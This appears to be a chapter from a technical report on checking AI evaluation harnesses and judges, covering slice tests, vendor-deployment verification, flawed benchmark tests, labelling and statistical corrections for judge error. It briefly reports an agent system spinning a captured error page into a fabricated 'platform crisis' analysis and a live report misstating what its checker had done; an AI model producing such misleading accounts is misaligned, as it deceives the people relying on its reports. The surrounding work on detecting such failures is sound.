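Failures in a small group of tests can also go almost unnoticed. Zhang and colleagues divided their ordering agent's software into layers, such as the filter that turns away off-topic requests and the step that breaks a request into smaller goals. They wrote a separate group of tests, called a slice, for each layer. All 238 tests passed on the unchanged system. They then broke seven layers one at a time and reran the tests.

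In six of the seven experiments, the overall pass rate fell by only 1.7 to 5.9 percentage points. The pass rate in the broken layer's slice fell by 25 to 91 points.

| Disabled part | Change in overall pass rate | Change in its own slice |
|---|---|---|
| Off-topic filter | −1.7 points | −36 points |
| Rule for escalating requests | −4.6 points | −50 points |
| Step that rewrites requests | −5.9 points | −80 points |
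| Step that breaks requests into goals | −5.9 points | −91 points |

Eleven of the 238 cases test the off-topic filter. Disabling it made four of them fail, which is 36% of the filter's cases but only 1.7% of the full set. In the seventh experiment, the researchers broke the step that matches a customer's words to menu items. Many other layers depend on that step, so the overall rate fell by 26.5 points and the rates for nine slices changed.

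Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a layer's own tests fail almost by definition when the layer breaks. Their more useful findings are that the total moved little and that few other slices moved with it. But they chose these faults themselves, and when they restored two real bugs from the agent's past, no slice moved because no test covered either behaviour.

Four of the 23 slices contained no cases, and the harness marks empty slices as "uncovered" instead of giving them 100%. One of the four concerned a fault that had already reached customers. After an over-strict repair, the agent failed to place an order in about half of the rounds in which the customer had explicitly confirmed it. The live judge's overall score barely moved, and the team found the fault only through an exhaustive human review.

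The study compared the agent with its own earlier results, not production, but the same arithmetic applies to any total. Developers should therefore compare harness and production separately for each important type of request and each type of failure, and treat any group with no cases as untested.

Evaluators cannot hold every group to the same statistical standard. If a sound harness has an 80% chance of passing in each of ten independent groups, it has only about an 11% chance of passing in all ten. A reasonable compromise is to run the formal equivalence test on the total and on the few groups the intervention is expected to affect, and to use the other comparisons to look for faults.

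### A public test of deployments

Companies keep most comparisons with production private, but Moonshot AI has published one that anyone can run. It releases the weights of its Kimi models, and other companies host copies and sell access to them. According to Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across these vendors, and customers had no easy way to check. The K2 Vendor Verifier treats Moonshot's own service as the reference and tests whether another deployment behaves the same way.

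*K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a documentation page for the open-source evaluation toolkit EvalScope, explains the toolkit's version of the procedure. The software sends a vendor conversations that Moonshot's official service has already answered, in which the model can call tools such as a web search. It records whether the vendor's model calls a tool where the official one did, summarises the matches as an F1 score, and checks whether each call has valid arguments. The rough pass mark is an F1 of 0.73.

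vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes what happened when an engineer ran this test on Kimi K2 with vLLM, a popular program for serving models. Moonshot's service had made 1,286 valid tool calls in 4,000 requests. The vLLM deployment made 218.

To find the cause, the engineer built the full text of each prompt outside vLLM and sent it to a simpler interface that bypassed vLLM's own formatting. Most of the failures disappeared, so the fault had to be in how vLLM prepared the prompt. He or she eventually found three problems:

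- vLLM silently dropped a setting that adds the marker for the start of the assistant's turn. Without it, the model carried on the conversation as plain text instead of answering.
- vLLM converted empty messages into a list, and the model's template printed the list into the prompt as if it were text.
- vLLM's parser discarded valid tool calls whose labels had a slightly different format. Moonshot's service avoids this by renaming old labels before the model sees them, a preprocessing step that the published weights do not include.

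After the repairs, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000 (the post gives both 971 and 1,007). The model on vLLM attempted 1,325 tool calls, 3% more than the official service's 1,286 valid ones. Despite these similar totals, the post's precision and recall figures imply that the two deployments disagreed about whether to call a tool in more than 400 of 4,000 requests. Both called one in about 1,086 requests, only vLLM did in about 239, and only the official service did in about 188.

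The repaired deployment had an F1 of 0.84, well above the pass mark, yet 24% of its tool calls were invalid. Some were for tools that the current request did not offer. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component that restricts what the model can write, and vLLM had no equivalent. The F1 score measures only the decision to call a tool, so a team that relied on it alone would have missed the invalid calls.

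The pass mark is also loose. A vendor that called tools exactly as often as Moonshot's service could make a different decision on nearly 700 of 4,000 requests and still reach 0.73. Some tolerance is necessary because a model that samples its words at random may not make the same decision twice. Moonshot could show how much is necessary by publishing the score its own service gets when compared with itself.

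Moonshot AI has since expanded the project. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that wrong sampling settings caused a significant portion of the odd benchmark results users had noticed. The new Kimi Vendor Verifier therefore first checks that a vendor enforces the right settings, and stops if the vendor doesn't. Separate tests then cover image processing, long answers, tool calls and coding, because each exposes different faults. The full sequence took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot competes with the vendors it tests, so customers have reason to want independent checks too.

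Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran such a check on hosted DeepSeek models in *Ventor-QTest*. They sent the same 12 short prompts repeatedly to the official service and six outside services, then compared the spread of each service's answers with the probabilities the official service reported. The official service, tested against itself as a control, showed no detectable deviation, while all six outside services deviated. Across the seven, the size of the deviation had little detectable relationship with accuracy on a set of hard science questions. Two deployments can evidently produce different text without failing at different rates, so a team that cares about the fail rate has to compare fail rates directly.

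Wu and colleagues also ran 20 longer tests on each service. One vendor, StreamLake, had the smallest typical deviation of all seven services but the second-largest maximum. A service that occasionally routes requests to a faulty server can look excellent on average, which is a reason to spread the comparison over several days. A dishonest vendor could also recognise the public test requests and send only those to a faithful copy of the model.

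## Calibrating a checker and keeping it calibrated

The comparisons so far have mostly treated the production validator's verdicts as correct. But the validator may be wrong, and a harness that matches it perfectly would then reproduce its mistakes.

Such a harness can still predict how many replies production will reject, because the validator's verdicts are the reference standard for that purpose. Developers need expert labels to find out how many replies are acceptable.

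Suppose experts read the order assistant's 1,000 stored replies. Of the 80 that the validator rejected, 20 are fine, because the validator enforces a length limit that the rest of the software no longer needs. Of the 920 it accepted, 30 contain a delivery date that the model invented. The validator therefore rejects 8% of replies, but 9% are bad (60 rejected and 30 accepted). An intervention that stops the model inventing dates would cut the share of bad replies from 9% to 6%, but the validator would still reject 8%. A harness that reproduces the validator exactly would report that the intervention had no effect.

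Calibrating a checker means measuring its errors against a reference standard and adjusting the checker until the errors are small enough for the decision at hand. Developers can calibrate a production validator the same way.

### A production judge that was wrong

*Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (Liu, Wu and Fang, 2026) describes software that writes questions about a customer database and queries meant to answer them. In the last step, GPT-4o mini judged whether each query answered its question. Its verdicts affected a tool that about 30 analysts used every day and the data for training in-house models, but nobody had measured whether it agreed with people.

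Analysts kept finding that the rejected queries looked fine, so two of the researchers labelled 234 cases, most of which the judge had flagged. The judge had flagged 148 of the 192 acceptable queries, or 77.1%. Its agreement with the human labels was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.04.

About two-thirds of these false alarms had the same cause. The preview of query results given to the judge sometimes contained customer grades such as "E" or "z". The judge treated only A to D as valid and rejected queries that returned other grades. Those grades were legitimate, and the question did not require removing them.

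The 77.1% overstates how often the judge was wrong in ordinary use, because the researchers picked most of the cases from those it had flagged. This gave them plenty of mistakes to study. The judge's kappa on typical cases, measured on a random sample of 200, was 0.42.

### Test suites as a reference standard

Software tests can be wrong too, even though they look more objective than a language-model judge. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems based on real faults in open-source projects. A model reads a description of the fault and writes a fix, which passes if it satisfies tests the model cannot see.

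OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct fix without a function of that name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description did not specify. One of these problems came from a code change that repaired three faults, although the description covered only one.

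OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, selecting ones that its model had struggled with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. Even 16% is large compared with the recent rise in the best reported score, which was six percentage points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

Flawed tests can also favour a model that has seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter missing from the description, and the model's reasoning showed that it had information about this parameter from the software's release notes. A model without that information could have written an equally good fix and failed.

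OpenAI advised developers to use SWE-bench Pro instead, then audited that benchmark in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated these under a researcher's supervision and confirmed that 200 were broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own view before they saw the automated analysis, and identified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. Neither review covered tasks the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher.

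Some of these tests had the opposite fault and accepted incomplete fixes. The engineers chose this label more often than any other for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. The best models pass 80.3% of the tasks, so if 30% are broken, at least 10 percentage points of that score must come from broken tasks.

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares the tests for SWE-bench Verified with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project's code. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches without being told who had written each one. Nearly all the patches had passed the tests, but the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those, some for style and others because the patch broke other code or did not fix the fault. Before it labels anything, a team has to choose whether to count a patch as a success when it passes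 the tests or only when it is good enough to merge.

The maintainers' decisions were also an imperfect standard. When METR showed them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%. The automated scores were still about 24 percentage points higher on average than the adjusted rates. The adjustment assumes that the maintainers were as needlessly strict with the AI patches as with the human ones. The maintainers also worked on old versions of the code without their usual automated checks, and the models had no chance to respond to criticism as a human contributor would. For that reason, METR does not claim that the results show a basic limit on what coding agents can do.

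In METR's study, maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one problem. This is compatible with OpenAI's 59.4% figure, because OpenAI selected problems that a strong model kept failing and checked whether the tests could reject a correct fix, while METR checked whether the tests had rejected a correct patch.

### Writing the rule and labelling outputs

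Developers should write the rule before anyone starts labelling. For the order assistant, the rule might be that a reply fails if it gives a delivery date that is not in the order record. Two people can apply that rule and expect to agree. If the rule is that unhelpful replies fail, each labeller has to decide what "unhelpful" means.

Yan's 2025 practitioner's guide, *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*, recommends pass-or-fail labels. People find it hard to distinguish a 3 from a 4 consistently on a five-point scale, and in Yan's experience teams always end up asking for a pass mark anyway. For example, *GANDR* (2026) had two people and a language-model judge score 120 AI-written legal answers from 1 to 5. They mostly agreed at both ends of the scale, but both people gave a 5 to every answer the judge gave a 4. None of those disagreements affected whether an answer passed.

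Yan also advises using a separate checker for each kind of failure. If a single judge assesses accuracy, tone and relevance together, developers cannot easily tell which of the three it gets wrong.

Next, experts label real outputs. Yan suggests at least 50 to 100 failures in a set of 200 or more, which a random sample rarely provides. At a fail rate of 8%, 200 random replies contain about 16 failures. At 0.1%, experts would have to label about 50,000 replies to find 50. Developers therefore have to oversample failures, so that the set contains a much larger share of them than production does.

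The number of failures determines how precisely a team can estimate the detection rate. If a checker catches four of five failures, the 95% interval for its detection rate runs from 28% to 99%. If it catches 40 of 50, the interval runs from 66% to 90%. Adding hundreds of acceptable replies would not narrow either interval, though it would improve the estimate of the false-alarm rate.

Raw accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is also misleading when most replies in the set are acceptable. If 0.1% of replies fail, a checker that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate. It would score higher than a checker that catches 90% of failures with a 1% false-alarm rate, which is 99.0% accurate.

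The way a team finds failures can bias its estimate of the checker's detection rate. If all the failures come from replies the checker flagged, the sample contains none that it missed, so the detection rate will appear to be 100%. The team should also label a random sample of unflagged replies and look for failures in other sources, such as customer complaints. It needs to record how it chose each reply so that it can reweight the sample later.

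Yan gets extra failures by running smaller, weaker models on the same inputs. Their natural mistakes resemble production failures more closely than mistakes a strong model invents on request, which tend to be too exaggerated or too subtle. But judges in the coding-agent comparison described earlier were more likely to accept failed fixes from better agents, so a checker calibrated only on a weak model's mistakes may miss more of a strong model's mistakes than the team expects.

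### Measuring disagreement between labellers

At least two people should label the same outputs independently, without knowing which system produced each one or what the checker decided. The labellers for *GANDR* used an interface that hid both, and the researchers set the minimum acceptable agreement with the judge in advance.

A realistic standard for a checker is how well people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a study of undesirable behaviour by AI models, the language-model judge agreed with human labellers almost as well as pairs of labellers agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.71 compared with 0.76), although the 0.76 figure comes from only 90 comparisons.

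Many teams do worse. Yan has often seen kappas of 0.2 to 0.3 between people, and reports that labellers tired from reviewing hundreds of samples can miss half the defects. If experts agree that little, a checker's score depends mostly on whose labels the team used. The team should read the disputed cases and look for a gap in the rule before it adjusts the checker.

Liu, Wu and Fang found such a gap when they sorted the database judge's false alarms into seven types. When a second person repeated the sorting, agreement between the two was low (a kappa of 0.29) because five of the types looked alike. With two types, the kappa rose to 0.47, which is still modest. Their basic labels were more reliable. An outside labeller, who saw neither those labels nor the judge's verdicts, agreed with the researchers on 95.7% of the 234 cases.

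### Tuning on one part and testing on another

Developers then split the labelled outputs into two parts. They use one part to tune the checker, for example by rewording the judge's prompt, and set the other aside until they have finished. A checker usually does better on the examples used to tune it, so only the part set aside gives a fair estimate of how it will perform on new outputs.

Yan suggests using 75% of the set for tuning and 25% for testing. With the smallest recommended set, though, the test part would contain only 12 or 13 failures. A checker that caught 11 out of 12 could have a true detection rate between 62% and almost 100%. A team with few failures should reserve more of them for the test, even if that leaves fewer for tuning.

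Tuning can replace one kind of error with the other. Liu, Wu and Fang tried four new prompts on GPT-4o mini, and every one cut false alarms but made the judge miss most of the bad queries. These are the results for the original and two of the new versions:

| Prompt | Acceptable queries flagged | Bad queries missed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | 14% |
| No preview of the results | 7% | 60% |
| Detailed scoring rules | 11% | 58% |

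Among the changes that kept the same model, hiding the preview worked best, raising kappa from 0.04 to 0.37. Replacing the model helped more. Qwen3.6-27B, an open model the company could run itself, reached 0.72 on the same cases and 0.94 on the random sample.

Developers should report a checker's missed failures and false alarms separately, because missed failures lower the measured fail rate and false alarms raise it. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) tested a judge on 292 human-labelled ways of combining conflicting changes to a program. The judge rejected all 111 bad ones, a detection rate of 100%, but also rejected 64 of the 181 acceptable ones, a false-alarm rate of 35%.

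The study therefore treats its reported success rates for language models as lower bounds. This is correct if the judge also rejects every bad solution by a language model, but the 292 labelled solutions came from conventional merging tools. On a separate blind sample, a judge that assessed whether a solution was valid on its own accepted two of the four bad solutions.

Developers can use the hidden part as a held-out test only once. If they change the checker in response to the result and test it on the same outputs again, those outputs have become part of the tuning set.

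### A held-out test of a rule-based checker

Fixed rules need held-out tests as much as language-model judges do, because people write rules with particular examples in mind. *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes isloss, a checker for software that translates conversations between AI companies' formats. This software can silently drop information. If it drops the flag showing that a tool has failed, for example, the model treats the error as an ordinary result. The checker applies 27 rules to the conversation before and after translation and needs no language model.

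The researchers used early test cases to refine the rules, then froze them. Language-model agents wrote new cases from the companies' specifications without access to the checker's code. Some cases contained a planted fault, and others a harmless format change that the checker should allow. The researchers did not count faults that left the translated conversation unchanged.

The checker caught 95 of 125 faults, a detection rate of 76.0% (95% interval 67.8% to 82.6%). It flagged 2 of 100 allowed changes, a false-alarm rate of 2.0% (0.6% to 7.0%). Including four later batches, it caught 160 of 220 faults and flagged 5 of 170 allowed changes. The test must include allowed changes because a checker that flagged everything would have caught all 125 faults.

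Planted faults may be easier or harder to catch than real ones, so the researchers also tested the checker on publicly reported bugs. It caught 45 of the 57 they could reproduce. Fourteen of the bugs they tried had appeared in the 50 hours after they finalized the rules, too late to have influenced the rules, and the checker caught 10 of those.

Human reviewers then examined 54 suspected defects that isloss had found in real translators. They confirmed 31, accepted 11 as legitimate changes and disagreed about 12. They had the most trouble with cases where the receiving format had no place for the lost information. Two pairs of reviewers differed by 37.5 percentage points on the same set of such cases. When the format could have kept the information, reviewers agreed on 24 cases and called 23 of them defects. Liu, Han and colleagues base their main result on these avoidable losses, which is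 sensible when people cannot apply a rule consistently.

### Tests with known failures

A held-out test takes too much labelling to repeat after every software update, but a team can rerun a small collection of known failures with little effort. If the checker suddenly accepts a reply it has always rejected, something has broken.

A correct verdict does not show which part of the checker produced it. The case may have triggered a different detector from the intended one, or the checker may be rejecting everything. Developers can find out by disabling one detector at a time. If the case meant to test that detector is still rejected, either another part of the checker is catching it or the checker flags too much.

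In *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, Wu (2026) used this test on an "observer", a program that checks what an AI agent system sends to its user for errors disguised as plausible text. In one incident, the system turned a captured error page into an analysis of a "platform crisis". The observer has five detectors based on such incidents, and a language-model judge examines anything they flag.

The detectors caught all six known failures. When Wu disabled the detector for each failure, all six went undetected. He had good reason to be suspicious, because 67 other checks in the same system had once run empty commands for months without anyone noticing.

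The detectors caught all six known failures and passed all four clean texts, but they missed all four failures of a new kind. All these samples are tiny, and with only four clean texts, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 60%. The rules were based on the six known failures, so catching them shows that the detectors work as designed but is little evidence that they will catch future failures. Wu and an AI assistant labelled the texts themselves, with no independent labeller.

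Tests on prepared cases can miss faults that appear in live use. On its first run in production, the observer wrongly flagged the star ratings that about ten sources repeated in their normal format. Wu was running it in shadow mode, which records its verdicts without affecting anything, so he could correct the rule before it caused trouble. The observer then flagged nothing during 26 days in shadow mode or the 12 recorded days of live use that followed.

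When a checker flags nothing, the system may be healthy or the checker may have stopped working. Wu reports the observer's live precision, the share of its flags that are correct, as undefined because the observer raised no flags. On the first live day, the system added the observer's verdicts only after it had prepared the quality score, so they could not have changed the score, but that day's report stated that they had. Developers can catch this kind of fault by sending a clearly marked known failure through the whole live path and checking that the alert arrives.

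### False alarms when failures are rare

Even a good checker produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose 0.1% of replies fail, and a checker has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Out of 100,000 replies, it gives these results:

| | Replies | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 100 | 90 |
| Acceptable replies | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,089 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flags, or about 8%, are real failures. Catching every failure would raise that share only to 9%. For half the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.09%.

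MagicSchool, whose AI tools millions of teachers use, had this problem with its own evaluators, which look for failures such as unsafe advice, factual errors and excessive praise. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) reports that the evaluators flagged about 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations over six months. Another language model re-examined the flagged failures and did not confirm 94% of them. Analysts had to search through the flags for the few that called for a product change.

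The team recalibrated 21 evaluators. It chose the best judge model for each and rewrote many of the rules so that only clear, serious failures counted. For most evaluators, it also ran the judge several times on the same reply and flagged the reply only if every run did.

After the changes, the number of flags on 2,482 artificial test cases fell from 4,002 to 88. Real failures accounted for 24 of the original flags (0.6%) and 43 of the later ones (48.9%). The team tuned the evaluators on these same cases and kept no separate test set, so the improvement may be smaller on new cases. The team also used fixed rules to check many of the original flags but read all 88 of the later ones.

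Requiring unanimous verdicts can make a checker miss more failures. If the runs were independent, requiring all three to flag a failure would cut a false-alarm rate of 1% to one in a million, but it would also cut a detection rate of 90% to 73%. In practice, a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so neither rate will fall that far.

To check for missed failures, Rohlfs and colleagues wrote 570 deliberately obvious ones, 12 to 79 for each of 21 evaluators, and every evaluator caught all of its cases. For the evaluator with only 12 cases, a perfect score is still compatible with a detection rate of 73.5%. The test included no moderate failures, so it can't estimate how many of those the evaluators miss.

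Choosing a checker by Youden's J can lead to the wrong choice when failures are rare, because J weights the detection and false-alarm rates equally. Liu, Han and colleagues compared isloss with a program that lists every difference between a translation and a trusted reference version. The program caught 124 of the 125 faults but flagged 15 of the 100 allowed changes. Its J was higher, at 0.84 against 0.74 for isloss. But if 1% of translations were faulty, only about 6% of the program's flags would be real faults, compared with 28% for isloss.

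A team that sends flags to human analysts needs very few false alarms, but one that only wants to estimate a fail rate can tolerate more if it has measured the checker's error rates well enough to correct for them.

### When to recalibrate

A checker's error rates measured in March may be wrong by June, even if nobody on the team has changed it. At MagicSchool, a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy evaluator, and the pass rate dropped from 97% to 11% in one day. Rohlfs and colleagues had to spend time establishing that the product had not changed.

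A new judge model may differ from the old one in more than strictness. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. The new Qwen model was somewhat more lenient. The new Mistral model gave a single score to 93% of the proposals, although it still wrote specific comments on each. With that model, 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. It could still distinguish good work from bad when it reviewed code, so a team has to test a new judge on the kind of material it will score.

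Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls before the new judge scores anything important. If its scores have bunched together, the team should not use it. If it ranks the items in a different order, the team has to score the old outputs again. If it is only stricter or more lenient throughout, a simple adjustment is enough. Zhang and Yang set the exact thresholds after seeing much of their data, then found that the thresholds gave the right diagnosis for two further pairs of models. For a checker that returns only pass or fail, developers can rerun the labelled set and recalculate the detection and false-alarm rates.

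Vendors do not always announce changes. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a way to tell a changed judge from a changed product. The team keeps a fixed set of outputs with human labels and regularly has the current judge score some of them again. Since neither the outputs nor the labels change, a lasting shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the labels must come from the judge. In 60 trials with a real change of judge version, the method detected the change every time and never attributed it to the product.

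Teams often test for a shift by repeating a significance test at the 5% level whenever a new score arrives. Each test adds another chance of a false alarm, and in Li's experiments 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed produced one. Li instead treats monitoring as a series of bets that the judge has changed. If it hasn't, a starting stake of 1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the team looks.

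A fixed set of labelled replies cannot reveal a change in the traffic. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can lose agreement with people because users start asking different things or the company adopts a new policy. If the order assistant begins to handle refunds, the judge may still score the old labelled replies perfectly while scoring the new ones incorrectly. The team needs to label replies from recent traffic, especially for types of request that have become more common.

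A new version of the validator or harness also makes the old baseline fail rate obsolete. In February 2026, the research group Epoch AI made a major upgrade to the software and token limits it uses for SWE-bench Verified, and models' scores rose significantly. Epoch AI retested key models and now leaves results from earlier versions out of its default chart, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. Changing the written rule has the same effect. When MagicSchool rewrote the rule for shallow answers and required five unanimous verdicts, the evaluator's flag rate fell from 54.7% to 0.12% on the same test cases and answers.

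Developers who store the unchanged system's outputs can compute a new baseline whenever the checker changes, without calling the product's model again. For example, if they remove the outdated length limit from the order assistant's validator, they can rerun it on the 1,000 stored replies. The 20 good replies that it used to reject will now pass, and the baseline will fall from 8% to 6%. An intervention that also scores 6% has made no difference, but it would look like an improvement against the old 8%.

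An intervention that changes the style of the replies, such as an instruction to give shorter answers, can also make the calibration obsolete. Experts should then label outputs from both the old and new systems, because of the differential error described earlier. *GANDR* did this on a small scale, with 20 answers from each of six systems, and the judge reached the required agreement on all six. Twenty answers can expose a judge that fails badly on one system, but measuring a two-point improvement will take many more.

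## Correcting a fail rate for known checker error

Developers who know a checker's detection and false-alarm rates can estimate the true fail rate without improving the checker. They need labels that fit the outputs they are scoring, and usually more labels than they expect.

### The Rogan-Gladen estimator

On average, a harness reports a fail rate of h = a + J × p, where a is the false-alarm rate, J is Youden's J and p is the true fail rate. Solving for p gives

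p = (h − a) / J.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

The checker in the earlier example has a detection rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, so J is 0.8. Before the intervention the harness reports 16.4%, which corrects to the true rate, (16.4 − 10) / 0.8 = 8%. Afterwards it reports 13.2%, which also corrects to the true rate, (13.2 − 10) / 0.8 = 4%.

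If the intervention also raises the false-alarm rate to 0.15, the harness reports 18.0%. A team that applies the old calibration gets (18 − 10) / 0.8 = 10%, but the true rate is 4%. The uncorrected rates show a false rise of 1.6 percentage points, and the old calibration enlarges it to 2. Using the checker's new error rates gives (18 − 15) / 0.75 = 4%.

The formula gives a negative fail rate whenever the checker flags a smaller share of replies than the assumed false-alarm rate. This can happen by chance or because the calibration does not fit. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) corrected for errors by a judge that decides whether recommended items exist in a catalogue. For a film catalogue, one of the judge's two error rates was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected figures were negative.

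Two recent papers on language-model judges treat a correct answer as the positive class: Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, and Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Their symbols convert as follows, with d as the detection rate:

| Symbol in the papers | Meaning | With failure as the positive class |
|---|---|---|
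| θ | True share of correct answers | 1 − p |
| p̂ | Share the judge accepts | 1 − h |
| q₁ | Share of correct answers the judge accepts | 1 − a |
| q₀ | Share of incorrect answers the judge rejects | d |

Their version of the estimator, θ = (p̂ + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1), therefore gives the same result as the one above. J is the same in both systems. The difference in accuracy between two models equals the difference in their fail rates with the opposite sign.

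### How precise the corrected rate is

A corrected rate contains chance error from the replies that the checker scored and from the labels that developers used to measure the checker. If the checker scores n replies, and the calibration set contains F failures and G acceptable replies, the variance that Lee and colleagues give becomes

[h(1 − h)/n + p² × d(1 − d)/F + (1 − p)² × a(1 − a)/G] / J².

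Suppose the order assistant's developers have 1,000 scored replies and a calibration set of 50 failures and 150 acceptable replies. Their corrected fail rate is 8%, with a 95% interval of about ±6.3 percentage points. If they knew the checker's error rates exactly, the interval would be ±2.9. Running the checker on a million more replies would narrow the interval only to ±5.6, because more than three-quarters of the variance comes from estimating the false-alarm rate on 150 replies.

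A weak checker widens the interval because the variance has J² in its denominator. If everything else stays the same, halving J quadruples the variance and doubles the interval's width. A team would then need four times as many labels and scored replies to return the interval to its original width.

Lee and colleagues adjust the interval for small samples. They add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind each of the checker's two error rates, and about two of each to the test results. They then recalculate the estimate, shift the interval's centre slightly, apply the variance formula and cut off any part of the interval below 0 or above 1. Without the imaginary results, a checker that caught all 12 of its test failures would be treated as certain to catch every failure.

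Simulations of the method used 1,000 scored answers, 200 labels, and a judge with a detection rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The corrected intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw score almost never did, except at a few accuracy levels where the judge's two kinds of error cancelled out.

Resampling is an alternative to the formula. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to classify pairs of items from different reviewers as similar or dissimilar. On labelled pairs, the model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar ones and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The study drew a new random sample of papers 10,000 times, each time with new values for the two accuracy rates, so the interval covered uncertainty from both the choice of papers and the accuracy estimates. The interval still depended on the assumption that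 those rates were constant across all 65,704 pairs.

Lee and colleagues also show how to divide a fixed number of labels between failures and acceptable replies. A team starts with a small pilot, such as ten of each, to get rough error rates. In this report's terms, it then aims for

F / G ≈ h / (1 − h) × √((1 − d) / a).

For the order assistant, this means about 33 failures and 167 acceptable replies out of 200, which gives an interval of ±6.1 points, compared with ±7.4 for an equal split. Yan's advice to collect at least 50 to 100 failures serves a different purpose, since developers need many failures to find out what a checker misses. When failures are rare, the false-alarm rate has more influence on the corrected total.

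Lee and colleagues say that about 200 labels can narrow the interval to less than 10 percentage points, but their example is a special case. The judge accepts 30% of answers, the same rate at which it accepts incorrect ones, so the corrected accuracy is zero and the half of the interval below zero is cut off. If the same judge accepted half the answers, 200 labels would give an interval about 21 points wide.

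### When the labels are better on their own

A team with enough expert time to label 200 replies could also choose them at random and ignore the checker. At a true fail rate of 8%, the 95% interval would be ±3.8 points, narrower than any of the corrected intervals above.

Lee and colleagues worked out when Rogan-Gladen correction does better than a plain random sample. If the judge is equally good at recognising correct and incorrect answers and can score unlimited outputs, J must be at least 0.71. Even then, correction helps only when the fail rate is not too close to 0 or 1. With a J of 0.8, the fail rate has to be between about 17% and 83%, so the order assistant does not qualify. For correction to do better there, its checker would need a false-alarm rate of about 5% or less with the same detection rate.

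The researchers estimated error rates for seven current judges on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' replies and vote for the better one. None of the judges was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference starts from the human-labelled average and uses the checker to adjust it. A random sample of 200 labelled replies may contain more failures than usual by chance. If the checker also flags a higher share of replies in that sample than in the rest of the traffic, failures are probably overrepresented in the sample, and the estimate should be lower than the sample's average.

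Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, describe a version that decides how far to trust the checker. For a fail rate, the estimate is

labelled fail rate + λ × (flag rate on unlabelled replies − flag rate on labelled replies).

The checker has no influence if λ is 0, and the formula is the original method, PPI, if λ is 1. PPI++ calculates λ from the labelled replies by dividing the covariance of labels and flags by the variance of the flags. It then reduces λ slightly if the unlabelled set is not much larger than the labelled one.

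Suppose experts find 20 failures in 200 random replies, or 10%. The checker flags 36 of the same replies, or 18%, and 16.4% of a much larger unlabelled set. If it caught 18 of the 20 failures, λ is 0.49. The corrected estimate is then 10 + 0.49 × (16.4 − 18), or about 9.2%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that with large samples PPI always has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect. For pass-or-fail outcomes, PPI++ with the best λ does as well as any standard estimator can. Their variance formulas give these margins for the order assistant, with 200 random labels and a very large number of replies scored by the checker:

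| Method | 95% margin around a fail rate of 8% |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | ±5.2 points |
| PPI | ±4.2 points |
| Labels alone | ±3.8 points |
| PPI++ | ±3.0 points |

PPI++ makes 200 labels as informative as about 305, which is useful but does not remove the need for experts.

The gap widens when the judge is poor. In simulations with a J of 0.2, Chen and colleagues found that Rogan-Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from PPI++. They also tried the methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three rival models, with labels for a random 10% of the comparisons. The 90% intervals for the win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan-Gladen, and the widest ruled out almost no possible win rates.

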